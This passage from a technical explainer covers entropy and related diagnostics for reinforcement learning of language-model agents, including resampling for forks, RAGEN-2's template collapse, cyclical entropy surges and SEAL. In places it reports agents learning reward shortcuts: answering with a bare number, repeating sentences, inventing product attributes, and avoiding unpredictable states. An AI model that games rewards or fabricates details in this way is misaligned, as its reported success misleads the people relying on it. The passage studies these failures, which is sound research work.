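| Choice of wording | 0.693 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Choice of method | 0.693 | 80% | 30% | 55% |

The difference appears only when someone resamples from that point. Keep the text before the token, force each plausible option in turn, let the model finish the answer many times, and compare the average rewards. With Q(s, a) for the average reward after option a, and V(s) for the average over all options, the spread is

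D(s)² = Σₐ π(a|s) (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

D is 0 for the choice of wording and 0.25 for the choice of method. The options should come from the likely tokens, such as those that together hold 95% of the probability. Almost any junk token would lower the reward, so including them would make every position look like a fork.

Pang and colleagues automated a version of this test. They took the five most uncertain positions in an answer, tried three alternative tokens at each and generated ten continuations per alternative. A position counted as a fork if, for at least one alternative, the share of continuations ending in a different answer passed a threshold. Their task was to decide whether two figures in company documents referred to the same fact. This task has only two possible answers, so a different answer always changes the reward, whereas in mathematics a wrong answer may be replaced by another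 wrong answer with the same reward.

Their test also lacks a baseline. A model can change its answer because of a random choice much later in the text, even if the tested token made no difference. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation (2024)* handles this by comparing the outcomes after an alternative token with those after the original, and calls the alternative a fork only if the two distributions differ by at least a set amount.

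An experiment by Zhou and colleagues on MATH500 shows how large this background variation is. For each problem, they generated one solution and resampled the rest of it 16 times from each of ten positions, five from the top 10% of entropy jumps and five from the bottom 10%. Resampling at the large jumps produced about ten different final answers in 16 attempts, while resampling at the small ones produced seven or eight. Entropy jumps therefore help to locate forks, but only modestly. Since each problem has one correct answer, most of the extra variety consisted of wrong answers.

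Skipping the test is also unsafe when two tokens look like synonyms. Many of the tokens that the Pilot Team swapped into the trained model's answers seemed interchangeable to a human reader, yet together they erased the benefit of training.

### Important and unimportant states in control

In control tasks, sorting states by entropy may not be informative. Wang and colleagues note that many control policies use a Gaussian with a preset standard deviation, which gives every state the same entropy. The MyoLeg policies adjusted their standard deviation during training but still used the same one in every state. A better approach is to group states by how much the choice of action changes the expected return, then log entropy within each group. This extends the resampling test to control, which the studies above did not try.

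For example, suppose a robot spends 90% of its time in wide halls, where small swerves don't matter, and 10% at junctions, where only one turn leads to the goal:

| Entropy in nats | Halls | Junctions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Later | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The mean stays the same even though the robot has almost stopped trying different turns. It may have learned the right turn or got stuck on the wrong one, and we would need to look at the return to tell which.

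In a simulator, an engineer can save a state, try each action in a fixed set, let the current policy finish the episode and compare the average returns. The comparison should weight all the actions equally, because weighting them by the policy's own probabilities, as the formula for D does, would make the junctions seem unimportant as soon as the policy stopped varying its turns. For bounded actions, the engineer should log the entropy of the executed actions in each group.

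### Costs and classification errors

Once the trainer has calculated entropy for every token, splitting it by percentile, role or position takes almost no extra computation. Resampling takes far more. Pang and colleagues' settings require 5 × 3 × 10 = 150 continuations per answer, or 7,500 for a fixed set of 50 answers, before adding a baseline. In control tasks, testing five actions in each of 200 states with 20 episodes per action takes 20,000 episodes. Some algorithms, including soft actor-critic, already learn an estimate of the return for each action. Using that estimate takes much less computation than resampling, but it can be wrong in states the agent rarely visits.

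Small samples produce false forks. If two tokens both have a true success rate of 55%, and each is tested with ten continuations, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Reducing that to five points takes about 200 continuations per token, so the test is more practical on a small fixed set of answers at a few checkpoints than throughout training.

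Misclassified tokens can make the count of high-entropy tokens rise while the number of real forks falls. For example, 100 tokens in a set of answers might be above the entropy cutoff, with only ten of them real forks. If training removes five of those forks while more varied wording pushes another ten tokens above the cutoff, the count rises to 105 even though half of the real forks are gone. Failed answers can also inflate the count, just as they raise mean entropy. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside (2026)* found that high-entropy tokens were more common in failed answers than in successful ones, while low-entropy tokens had almost the same distribution in both. The count, like the mean, therefore needs to be measured separately for right and wrong answers.

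An entropy cutoff also misses some forks. In *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding (2026)*, a study of a multimodal agent, 20.8% of the identified fork steps had entropy at or below the average for their trajectory. Those cases were typically short or easy. A model can also be confidently wrong at a decisive token, and a test limited to uncertain positions would miss that error. Resampling some randomly chosen low-entropy positions as well gives an estimate of how many forks the cutoff misses.

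## RAGEN-2: stable entropy while the reasoning ignores the prompt

Resampling an answer shows how much one choice matters for one problem, but not whether the model would have reasoned differently about another. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents whose reasoning kept varying between attempts while having less and less to do with the task. They call this template collapse. For example, an agent solving a box-pushing puzzle might write "I should plan carefully and move toward the target" in a dozen wordings, each of which would suit any other level equally well. In the group's earlier *RAGEN* project, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already warned that without careful reward design, agents may learn shortcuts that bypass reasoning.

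### Variety within a prompt and between prompts

Let X be the prompt and Z the reasoning text the model writes in response. For an agent, X includes everything it has seen and written up to that turn, and Z leaves out the action itself. A standard identity splits the variety of the reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the total variety of reasoning across all prompts. H(Z|X), the conditional entropy, is the variety among attempts at the same prompt, which is what the usual entropy curve tracks. I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt, or equivalently, how much you can learn about which prompt is being answered from the reasoning alone.

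Suppose there are eight prompts, and the model answers each with one of four equally likely texts. If every prompt has its own four texts, there are 32 in all, so H(Z) is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. H(Z|X) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the mutual information is the remaining 2.08 nats. If all eight prompts instead share the same four texts, H(Z|X) is still 1.39 nats, but the mutual information is zero.

The two parts give four combinations, which Wang and colleagues name as follows:

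| | Reasoning depends on the prompt | Reasoning ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts vary | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Attempts are nearly identical | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

An entropy curve distinguishes the top row from the bottom row but not the left column from the right. RAGEN-2 regards compressed reasoning as too deterministic, but a model that reliably writes one sound argument for each problem may have finished learning.

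### Matching each text to its prompt

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, because that would require each text's probability under every possible prompt. Wang and colleagues instead use only the prompts in the current training batch. For each reasoning text, the model calculates how likely it would have been to write that text under each prompt in the batch. The text counts as a match if it is most likely under the prompt it was written for. The retrieval accuracy is the share of texts that match.

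This made-up example has three prompts, A, B and C, and one text for each. The numbers are log-probabilities in nats, so the one closest to zero is the best match.

| Text written for | Model 1: under A | under B | under C | Model 2: under A | under B | under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **−40** | −52 | −55 | −41.2 | **−41.0** | −41.3 |
| B | −49 | **−41** | −50 | **−40.9** | −41.0 | −41.1 |
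| C | −50 | −49 | **−42** | −40.9 | −41.1 | **−40.8** |

All three of the first model's texts fit their own prompts best, so its retrieval accuracy is 100%. Only text C does for the second model, so its accuracy is one in three, as expected by chance. But the average log-probability under the true prompt is −41 for both models, so both have an estimated conditional entropy of 41 nats per text.

With P prompts, chance is 1/P, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts. The main training batches in *RAGEN-2* contained eight prompts, so chance was 12.5%.

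A continuous version of the measure takes the text's log-probability under its true prompt and subtracts the log of its average probability over all the prompts. In the example, this gives 1.10 nats per text for the first model and 0.03 for the second. With P prompts, the value can't exceed ln P, because the true prompt is included in the average. The first model is already at this ceiling, which is ln 3 in the example and would be 2.08 nats with eight prompts. The measure can detect reasoning that has stopped depending on the prompt, but because of the ceiling it can't distinguish reasoning that picks up a few details of a problem from reasoning worked out in full for that problem.

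The measurement requires extra scoring but no second model or newly generated text. A batch of 128 texts and eight prompts has 1,024 text-prompt pairs, of which ordinary training uses only 128.

### Success fell after the matches did

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model, for up to 400 iterations. In each iteration, the model made 16 attempts at each of eight prompts. Most runs used PPO, and others used GRPO or one of two GRPO variants. The seven environments included Sokoban, in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, and FrozenLake, in which it crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. The other five covered mathematics, the Countdown number puzzle, web search, online shopping and programming. The main results tables cover Sokoban, FrozenLake, Countdown and mathematics.

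In ordinary training, retrieval accuracy declined before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Wang and colleagues show this order in their training curves but don't give the gap in steps, so it is hard to tell how long an engineer would have had to act. They also describe entropy spiking as retrieval accuracy fell, so it was not strictly stable. An engineer could have noticed the spike but might well have taken it for renewed exploration. Agents' entropy can also surge for other reasons, as the next case shows.

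RAGEN-2 then compares runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and levels of prompt filtering (described below). The best variant of its measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. The +0.39 is modest, accounting for only about 15% of the variation in the runs' ranks. The correlation is also across runs, so it doesn't show how well a drop in the measure within one run predicts that run's decline. And because filtering tended to raise both the measure and task success, part of the correlation may reflect which runs used filtering.

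Format compliance and response length are easier to measure than mutual information, but neither worked as a substitute for it. In some runs, the model wrote its answers in the required format almost every time even though mutual information was low. Wang and colleagues treat falling response length as a symptom of template collapse, but length fell in all eight of the training runs they plotted, including a Sokoban run with their own remedy applied. Length can also fall for unrelated reasons. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), responses shortened sharply after about 70 steps because the model was improving faster when it answered without reasoning.

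### When attempts earn similar rewards

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns about the same reward. Write s for the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to make an attempt more likely, and A for the attempt's advantage, its reward minus the average for that prompt. The reward gradient for prompt x is the average of A × s, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

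‖g(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R|x) × √E‖s‖²

Var(R|x) is the within-prompt reward variance, which measures how much rewards differ between attempts at the same prompt. It appears because the average of A² is, by definition, the variance of the reward. If an agent earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the standard deviation of its reward is 0.5 when it succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Other things being equal, the ceiling on the reward gradient is five times lower in the second case.

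The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the reward, so they don't shrink when the reward gradient does. If the reward gradient has size 1 and the other two terms together have size 0.1, those terms are a small correction. If the reward gradient then shrinks to 0.1, they make up half of the update. According to Wang and colleagues, these terms push the reasoning on every prompt in the same general way, which gradually removes the differences in reasoning between prompts.

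To compare the reward gradient with the combined gradient of the KL and entropy terms, RAGEN-2 sorted prompts by reward variance into six equal groups and measured both gradients in each group. The reward gradient grew from each group to the next as variance increased, while the combined gradient stayed flat. The main text and the figure's caption disagree about the group with the lowest variance. According to the main text, the reward gradient nearly vanishes there, but according to the caption, a substantial gradient remains with almost no useful signal in it.

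Both are possible, depending on the algorithm. The inequality assumes that the baseline is the prompt's true average reward. PPO uses a learned estimate, which can be wrong, so identical rewards can still produce nonzero advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies trivial differences between them. In Sokoban, every action costs 0.1 points. If eight attempts all fail but one takes one fewer action than the others, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 2.6, the same as if it alone had solved the puzzle. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* proves that this division makes the gradient noisier as reward variance falls.

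Other work supports the first half of the explanation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL term dominated the update on mathematics problems that a small model always solved or always failed. Such prompts can become common as training goes on. *SEVA* (2026) trained a model to check whether sources support a claim. After 350 GRPO steps, the standard deviation of rewards within a group had shrunk to about 0.05, and the gradient was effectively zero.

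### Training on one quarter of the prompts

For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts in each Sokoban batch by reward variance and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking:

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
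| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Success roughly halved between the second quarter and the third. The two lowest quarters had about the same success, which isn't surprising because their variances overlap. Entropy was nearly as high in the lowest quarter as in the highest, so it would not have distinguished the best run from one of the worst. Wang and colleagues don't specify which version of their measure this comparison uses. If it is retrieval accuracy, even 0.73 is far above the 0.125 expected by chance, so the collapse was only partial.

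The experiment shows that the model learns more from prompts with varied rewards, but it doesn't establish that the KL and entropy terms caused the worse results on low-variance prompts. At these success rates, most low-variance prompts were probably puzzles that the model failed every time, and a model that trains only on those has little to learn from, with or without regularisation.

There are also reasons to doubt that the KL penalty erases differences between prompts. It pulls the model toward the reference policy, which does respond to prompts. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the reference on every prompt must have mutual information similar to the reference's. In one set of their training curves, the mutual-information measures stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as a remedy, but dropped sharply in the baseline run.

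The argument against the entropy bonus is somewhat stronger, because the bonus rewards only conditional entropy and, by the identity above, mutual information falls whenever conditional entropy rises by more than total entropy. Training on low-variance prompts with and without each term would be a more direct test.

Another result does not fit the explanation well. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the half of the prompts with the lowest reward variance reached 29% on Sokoban, while a model trained on all the prompts reached 17%. A model trained on the other half did much better than both, as expected, at 44%. The low-variance run also had by far the highest entropy, at 5.31, compared with 1.47 for the high-variance run.

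### Keeping the prompts with varied rewards

The remedy in *RAGEN-2* is to filter out uninformative prompts. After the agent attempts the prompts, the filter ranks them by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the filter keeps only the first two, which account for 9 of the total of 10. The number of prompts kept therefore varies by batch. On Sokoban, it averaged 3.2 out of eight.

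With PPO and the three-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and on FrozenLake from 67.0% to 77.9%. Scores on the two math tasks, already above 92%, hardly changed. Across all algorithms, model sizes and tasks in the main comparison, success rates rose in 30 of 40 cases and fell in eight, by at most three points. Each step also took 26–41% less time on Sokoban because the filter discards data before the update.

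The size of the gain from filtering is uncertain, as it was 8, 16 and 20 points in three Sokoban comparisons with apparently the same settings. These figures are based on peak scores, so they don't show how well a run held up afterwards. Training without filtering on 128 different puzzles per iteration, with one attempt at each, produced a score of 23.6%. Filtering reached the same score in one of the comparisons, using eight puzzles with 16 attempts at each. More varied prompts may therefore provide some of the benefit of filtering.

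Filtering stops helping when the rewards depend mostly on luck. Wang and colleagues varied how often the ice in FrozenLake sent the agent in a random direction. Filtering clearly helped when up to half of the moves were random, but the advantage disappeared at 80–100%. Reward variance comes from both the agent's choices and chance. If a coin toss decided every reward, each prompt would have the highest variance possible for a reward of 0 or 1, and there would be nothing to learn. A filter that selects for reward variance can therefore keep prompts whose rewards are mostly noise.

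Filtering also helps little when all prompts have similar variance, because it discards useful data. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by the mean of those variances. The ratio was above 1.1 in two Sokoban setups where filtering helped and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setup where it lowered performance by five points. Three setups are too few to establish a cutoff.

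Varied rewards can reinforce the wrong behavior even when the environment is deterministic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* trained models on one mathematics problem at a time. Training on a problem that the original model had failed in all eight attempts sometimes improved its scores on other problems and sometimes made them much worse. In one harmful case, the model received full reward for answering a geometry problem with only "40" and no reasoning. A rare success of that kind creates reward variance, and training then reinforces the shortcut.

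Reward variance is still worth logging, since calculating it from the rewards takes almost no extra computation. Wang and colleagues stop a run if the variance stays below 10% of its early average for five iterations in a row. The mean reward should be on the same chart, because variance falls to zero both when the model solves every attempt and when it fails every attempt. For a reward of 0 or 1, variance rises with the success rate until the model succeeds half the time, which may explain part of the 0.63 correlation Wang and colleagues found between reward variance and task reward.

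### Reasoning that mentions the prompt without using it

Some of the Sokoban runs show high retrieval accuracy with poor results, or the reverse. Retrieval accuracy and entropy are from the step at which success peaked:

| Prompts kept | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Those accounting for 90% of reward variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Those with at least 20% of the highest variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
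| Selected by response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

The most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the highest entropy. The run with the highest retrieval accuracy was the least successful, and its success rate later fell below 1%.

A model can easily have high retrieval accuracy and poor results. For example, it could copy three numbers from the problem and then write 100 words of boilerplate. If each number has a probability of 0.9 under the true prompt and 0.001 under any other, the three numbers make the text's log-likelihood 3 × ln 900, or 20.4 nats, higher under the true prompt. The boilerplate is equally likely under every prompt, so it cancels out. Retrieval accuracy would be close to 100%, although the model has done nothing with the numbers except copy them.

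The measure would also miss the one per cent leak from the first section, because the leak's junk tokens have the same probability whatever the prompt. In later turns of an episode, the reasoning may match its context only because it continues the agent's own earlier text, so it makes sense to log the first turn separately. The measure doesn't count strategies either, since that requires comparing correct solutions to the same problem.

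Low retrieval accuracy can also be harmless. Two mazes that differ only in a distant corner may require the same first move and the same reasoning. A batch of similar prompts will therefore score lower than a batch of very different ones, so the measure is easiest to interpret on a fixed set of prompts.

An engineer can separately test whether a model uses its reasoning by replacing that reasoning with other text. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) used a text of similar length written for a different question, then recalculated the probability of the original answer. That probability dropped on average for every model tested, so the models' answers depended on the content of their reasoning.

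*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) found a different result for agents. It inserted reasoning that supported an action other than the one the prompt alone suggested. In the household-task environment ALFWorld, later checkpoints more often ignored the inserted reasoning and kept the original action. Such an agent could write pure boilerplate and still act sensibly, which may be one reason mutual information correlates only modestly with success.

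## Tool-using agents: entropy that surges and subsides in cycles

An agent's entropy can surge in the middle of training and then return to normal while bad habits from the surge remain. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) describe this pattern in language models that learn to use tools. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion, mainly in two environments. In ALFWorld, the agent uses text commands to do household chores, such as heating an egg and putting it on the countertop. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop with over 1.1 million products for one that matches an instruction.

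The agent made eight attempts at each task. Success earned 10 points and failure 0, with a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. Li and colleagues used both GRPO and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares the actions the agent took in the same state in different attempts.

### Three phases

In the first phase, entropy falls as the agent learns the required format. A shop or search engine can execute a command only if the agent writes it in the exact format, and the share of valid actions rose sharply early in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of tasks but formats only 10% of its attempts correctly. If formatting and problem-solving are independent, it succeeds 6% of the time. Improving formatting by ten points would add six points of success, while improving problem-solving by ten points would add only one. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Because the Llama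 models could not produce valid attempts, Li and colleagues first trained them on example agent transcripts, which made this phase much shorter.

In the second phase, entropy rises sharply, often while the reward stalls or falls. In the third, entropy gradually subsides, and then the next surge begins.

Li and colleagues say that single-turn reasoning tasks don't show these cycles, although entropy can also surge outside agent training. It did so without a bonus in the mathematics runs of *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, where most of the growth likewise came from penalised answers. The evidence for a full cycle is weaker for the smaller models on WebShop, where Li and colleagues describe a sharp rise late in training but no subsequent fall.

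### Whether an entropy bonus was active

The training objective in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* has no entropy bonus, and the appendix doesn't list one. The appendix gives a KL coefficient of 0.01 for ALFWorld and WebShop. The settings mostly follow *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced GiGPO and doesn't list an entropy bonus either.

A small entropy bonus could still have been active, because the training library, verl, has changed its default coefficient. verl's *Config Explanation* for version 0.3 gives 0.001, while the documentation for version 0.4.1 gives 0. The appendix doesn't name the version, so the training may have used 0.001 unless the scripts overrode the default. In one of the Skywork setups described earlier, a coefficient of 0.001 was enough to make entropy explode. The explanation below doesn't require a bonus, but one could have made the surges larger.

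### How penalising wrong attempts can hurt correct ones

A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and uses it to calculate the next token's probabilities. When an update makes one text less likely, it also changes the probabilities of texts with similar hidden states. Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each attempt and found that the averages for correct and wrong attempts overlapped heavily.

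Such overlap is expected, because attempts at the same chore pass through many of the same situations. In a run analysed in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization*, more than 65% of states recurred across attempts. By iteration 140, most states appeared six to eight times in a group of eight attempts. The success rate had levelled off above 80% by then, so overlap isn't necessarily harmful.

To see when it does harm, let gⱼ be the gradient of attempt j's log-likelihood. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ is positive if making attempt j more likely also makes attempt i more likely. With advantages A and learning rate η, a small update changes the log-likelihood of attempt i by

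η Σⱼ Aⱼ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

Averaged over a group of G attempts, the change is

η Σⱼ Aⱼ cⱼ, where cⱼ = (1/G) Σᵢ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

Here cⱼ is the gradient interference of attempt j. The group's average log-likelihood falls when Σⱼ Aⱼcⱼ is negative. Because the advantages sum to zero, this sum would be zero if every attempt had the same interference. The average therefore falls only if the wrong attempts interfere more than the correct ones, so similarity alone is not enough.

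Take two correct attempts with an advantage of +1 and two wrong ones with −1. Let the gradients have length 1 for the correct attempts and 2 for the wrong ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between any two. The interference is then 1.25 for each correct attempt and 2.6 for each wrong one, so the sum is 2 × 1.25 − 2 × 2.6 = −2.7. The table compares this with a similarity of 0.2:

| Change in log-likelihood, in units of η | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.2 |
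|---|---|---|
| Each correct attempt | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| Each wrong attempt | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Group average | −2.7 | −1.8 |

At the higher similarity, a correct attempt gains 1 from its own reward and 0.8 from the other correct attempt, but loses 1.6 to each wrong one, so it becomes less likely even though the update was supposed to reinforce it. At the lower similarity, it becomes more likely. In this example, correct attempts become less likely whenever the similarity is above one third. The group average falls in both cases, because training is meant to make wrong attempts less likely, so an engineer should track the likelihood of the correct attempts separately.

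Li and colleagues measured interference for Llama 3.2-3B on WebShop immediately before and after an entropy surge. Before the surge, attempts with lower advantages had clearly higher interference. Afterwards, the relationship was much flatter. Their explanation predicts this, but the comparison covers only one surge and doesn't show when the interference built up.

### From lower likelihood to higher entropy

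The next step uses an identity for the entropy of whole attempts y:

dH/dt = −Cov( ln π(y), d ln π(y)/dt )

If the most likely attempts lose likelihood relative to the others, the covariance is negative and entropy rises. Li and colleagues argue that this happens after the first phase because valid attempts are by then the likely ones, and their average log-likelihood declines. They infer the sign of the covariance from that decline but don't report the covariance itself.

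This decline is unlikely to give much early warning. Entropy is minus the average log-likelihood of sampled attempts, so once nearly all of them are valid, the average log-likelihood of the valid ones is almost the same quantity with the sign reversed. Dashboards average entropy over tokens, so the two curves may not match exactly, but neither should lead the other by much. A better method is to save a set of correct attempts and rescore them at later checkpoints, which keeps the text fixed.

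The third phase reverses the process. A flatter policy samples more varied attempts, which interfere less with each other, so the correct ones can become more likely again. As the policy concentrates on them, the attempts grow similar and the next surge can start. The measurements around the WebShop surge support the first half of this loop. Li and colleagues don't track similarity through a full cycle, so the second half remains a plausible interpretation of the entropy curves.

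### A measured sequence in search agents

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) give a clearer order of events in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to answer questions using a search engine. In their main example, the likelihood of correct answers stagnated and then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward kept rising. Around step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and the reward started to fall. Entropy rose slowly at first, then surged in this last stage.

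Another test avoids the mirror-image problem. For each question in a small sample, the researchers applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured how it changed the log-likelihood of the same correct answers. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions.

By step 140, about 60% of the wrong attempts in these runs opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it penalised those good searches along with the bad answers. From about step 80, the policy also assigned wrong attempts lower probability than correct ones, and unlikely tokens produce larger gradients, as in the example above.

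Deng and colleagues then penalized updates that lower the likelihood of an action in an attempt with an advantage of zero or above. Without the penalty, training collapsed around step 200. With a penalty weight of 0.01 it collapsed around step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 it was still stable at step 500. This is stronger causal evidence than the before-and-after comparison on WebShop, because here they intervened directly on the likelihood and the outcome changed.

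The underlying effect isn't specific to agents. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already found that GRPO's penalties on wrong answers can leave correct answers barely more likely, or even less likely, than before. The effect may be stronger in agents because their attempts share so many actions.

### Repeated sentences and invented products

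Li and colleagues collected 1,024 attempts at each of several checkpoints to see how the surges affected behaviour. They measured the share of repeated sentences in each attempt and how often the agent selected product attributes that were not on the web page. Both rates rose markedly during surges with both training algorithms, and format errors also rose in runs with smaller models. A sample of 1,024 is large enough to detect fairly small changes. If the agent invents attributes in 5% of attempts, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, or somewhat more if attempts at the same task resemble each other.

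These habits often continued after the surge, and some grew worse as entropy fell, probably because the reward depends mainly on the outcome. An agent that repeats itself three times and then buys the right product still earns its 10 points, so training reinforces the repetition along with the purchase. The timing fits this explanation, but Li and colleagues didn't test it, for example by withholding the reward from repetitive attempts.

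Entropy can therefore return to normal without the agent recovering, because the policy may simply have become more certain of its bad habits. Repetition can also lower entropy, since a copied sentence is easy to predict. Suppose a healthy agent averages 0.30 nats per token and a surge doubles that to 0.60. If half of its tokens then become near-certain copies of earlier sentences, the mean falls back to about 0.30, even though the other half still averages 0.60.

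*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a more extreme case with a different cause. Wang trained Qwen3 agents on ALFWorld with a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. In groups where every attempt failed the task, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified that reward, and the agents learned to stay where everything was predictable. Their success rate fell to zero. Entropy later climbed back to between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model's size, but the success rate did not recover.

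Repetition and fabrication rates are more direct tests of recovery. They should be compared with the rates at a checkpoint from before the surge, since the most recent checkpoint may already have the same faults. (The later ProRL case covers comparisons with earlier checkpoints.) RAGEN-2's mutual information measure could miss repetition, because a repeated sentence about the right product still matches its prompt.

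### Training the model to tell its attempts apart

If similar hidden states cause the interference, separating them should reduce it. Li and colleagues therefore propose SEAL, an auxiliary loss added to the usual one:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + α × SEAL loss

A small classifier takes the hidden state at each token and predicts whether the token came from a correct or a wrong attempt. The SEAL loss is the classifier's cross-entropy error. Minimising it trains both the classifier and the language model, which separates the hidden states of correct attempts from those of wrong ones. The agent doesn't need the classifier after training.

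With SEAL, entropy curves were smoother and the agents repeated themselves less. Success on WebShop changed as follows:

| | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, GRPO | 0% | 79.69% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, GiGPO | 75.00% | 78.90% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, GRPO, average of three runs | 67.11% | 76.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, average of three runs | 76.95% | 77.73% |

The most striking result, the jump from 0 to 79.69%, compares SEAL with a run that had collapsed. Switching to GiGPO without SEAL also avoided the collapse and reached 75%. Across three runs, scores had a standard deviation of three to four points. The average gain of almost ten points for Llama 3.2-3B is well above that variation, but the gain for Qwen2.5-7B is not.

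SEAL's success is only indirect evidence for the explanation, because an auxiliary loss can help for unrelated reasons. In another part of the study, Wang trained a four-billion-parameter ALFWorld agent to write out its next observation as an auxiliary task. Success averaged 61% over three runs, against about 47% without the task. But success averaged 66% when Wang replaced the correct observations with shuffled or random text, so the content of the auxiliary task wasn't responsible for the gain. A version of SEAL with randomly assigned labels would show whether separating correct from wrong attempts matters.

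SEAL also can't separate attempts until their text differs, because identical text produces identical hidden states. This limits its effect on shared opening actions, and in Deng and colleagues' runs the first action's likelihood fell faster than the second's.

### The order of the signals

Neither study measured every signal at every step, so this ranking is partly an inference from the mechanism:

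| Signal | When it moved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient interference | High before a surge, lower after it | Two measurements around one WebShop surge |
| Likelihood of correct attempts | About 60 steps before the reward fell | One search-agent run |
| Likelihood of valid attempts | Roughly together with entropy | Training curves, and the definition of entropy |
| Entropy | Slow rise, then a surge around the time the reward fell | Training curves from both studies |
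| Repetition and invented attributes | During the surge, and often after it | 1,024 attempts at selected checkpoints |
| Reward | Stalled before or during a surge, and in the worst case collapsed after it | Training curves from both studies |

The 60-step lead is over the training reward, not a held-out score. Li and colleagues don't give lead times for any signal. The reward ranks last only when the signal is its collapse. On ALFWorld, the smaller models' reward had already levelled off when entropy began to rise, so a stalled reward can appear first, although it may also mean that the agent has finished learning.

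Format errors are a less dependable signal. Verma recommends watching for a rising rate of outputs that the software can't parse, as an early sign that a tool-using agent is drifting. The format errors in Li and colleagues' runs fit that advice. But in Deng and colleagues' runs, the share of valid searches and the response length both stayed almost constant while entropy surged.

Combining signals may work better than relying on one. Wang built an alarm that goes off only when entropy has declined, the agent predicts its observations almost perfectly, and its episodes run close to the time limit. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and tested the alarm on three others, where it went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before collapse. It raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Entropy alone would have been misleading, because one successful run dropped to 0.04 nats shortly before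 its success rate doubled. The rule applies only to agents with a prediction reward, and it requires a fall in entropy, so it would need redesigning for surges.

Rescoring saved correct attempts is the most practical of the early measurements for surges. It requires no new text and, unlike measuring interference, no separate gradient for each attempt. The saved set should include several solutions to each task, because an agent that has only switched from one good solution to another will also make the old one less likely.

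## A search agent: reading entropy against the held-out score

An entropy curve is easier to interpret next to the held-out score, and the best-known attempt to connect the two is a simple formula. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty and fitted

R = −a exp(H) + b

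where R is the held-out score, H is the mean token entropy, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is at least 1, the score can't exceed b − a, which it reaches at H = 0. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, for example, the score is 15% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 37% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. A run that has fallen to 0.1 nats has only three points left to gain.

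The formula fitted 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or programming. Changing the training algorithm did not change the curve for Qwen2.5-7B. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point, so an engineer can estimate early in such a run where the score will level off. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns.

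### Why adding entropy need not raise the score

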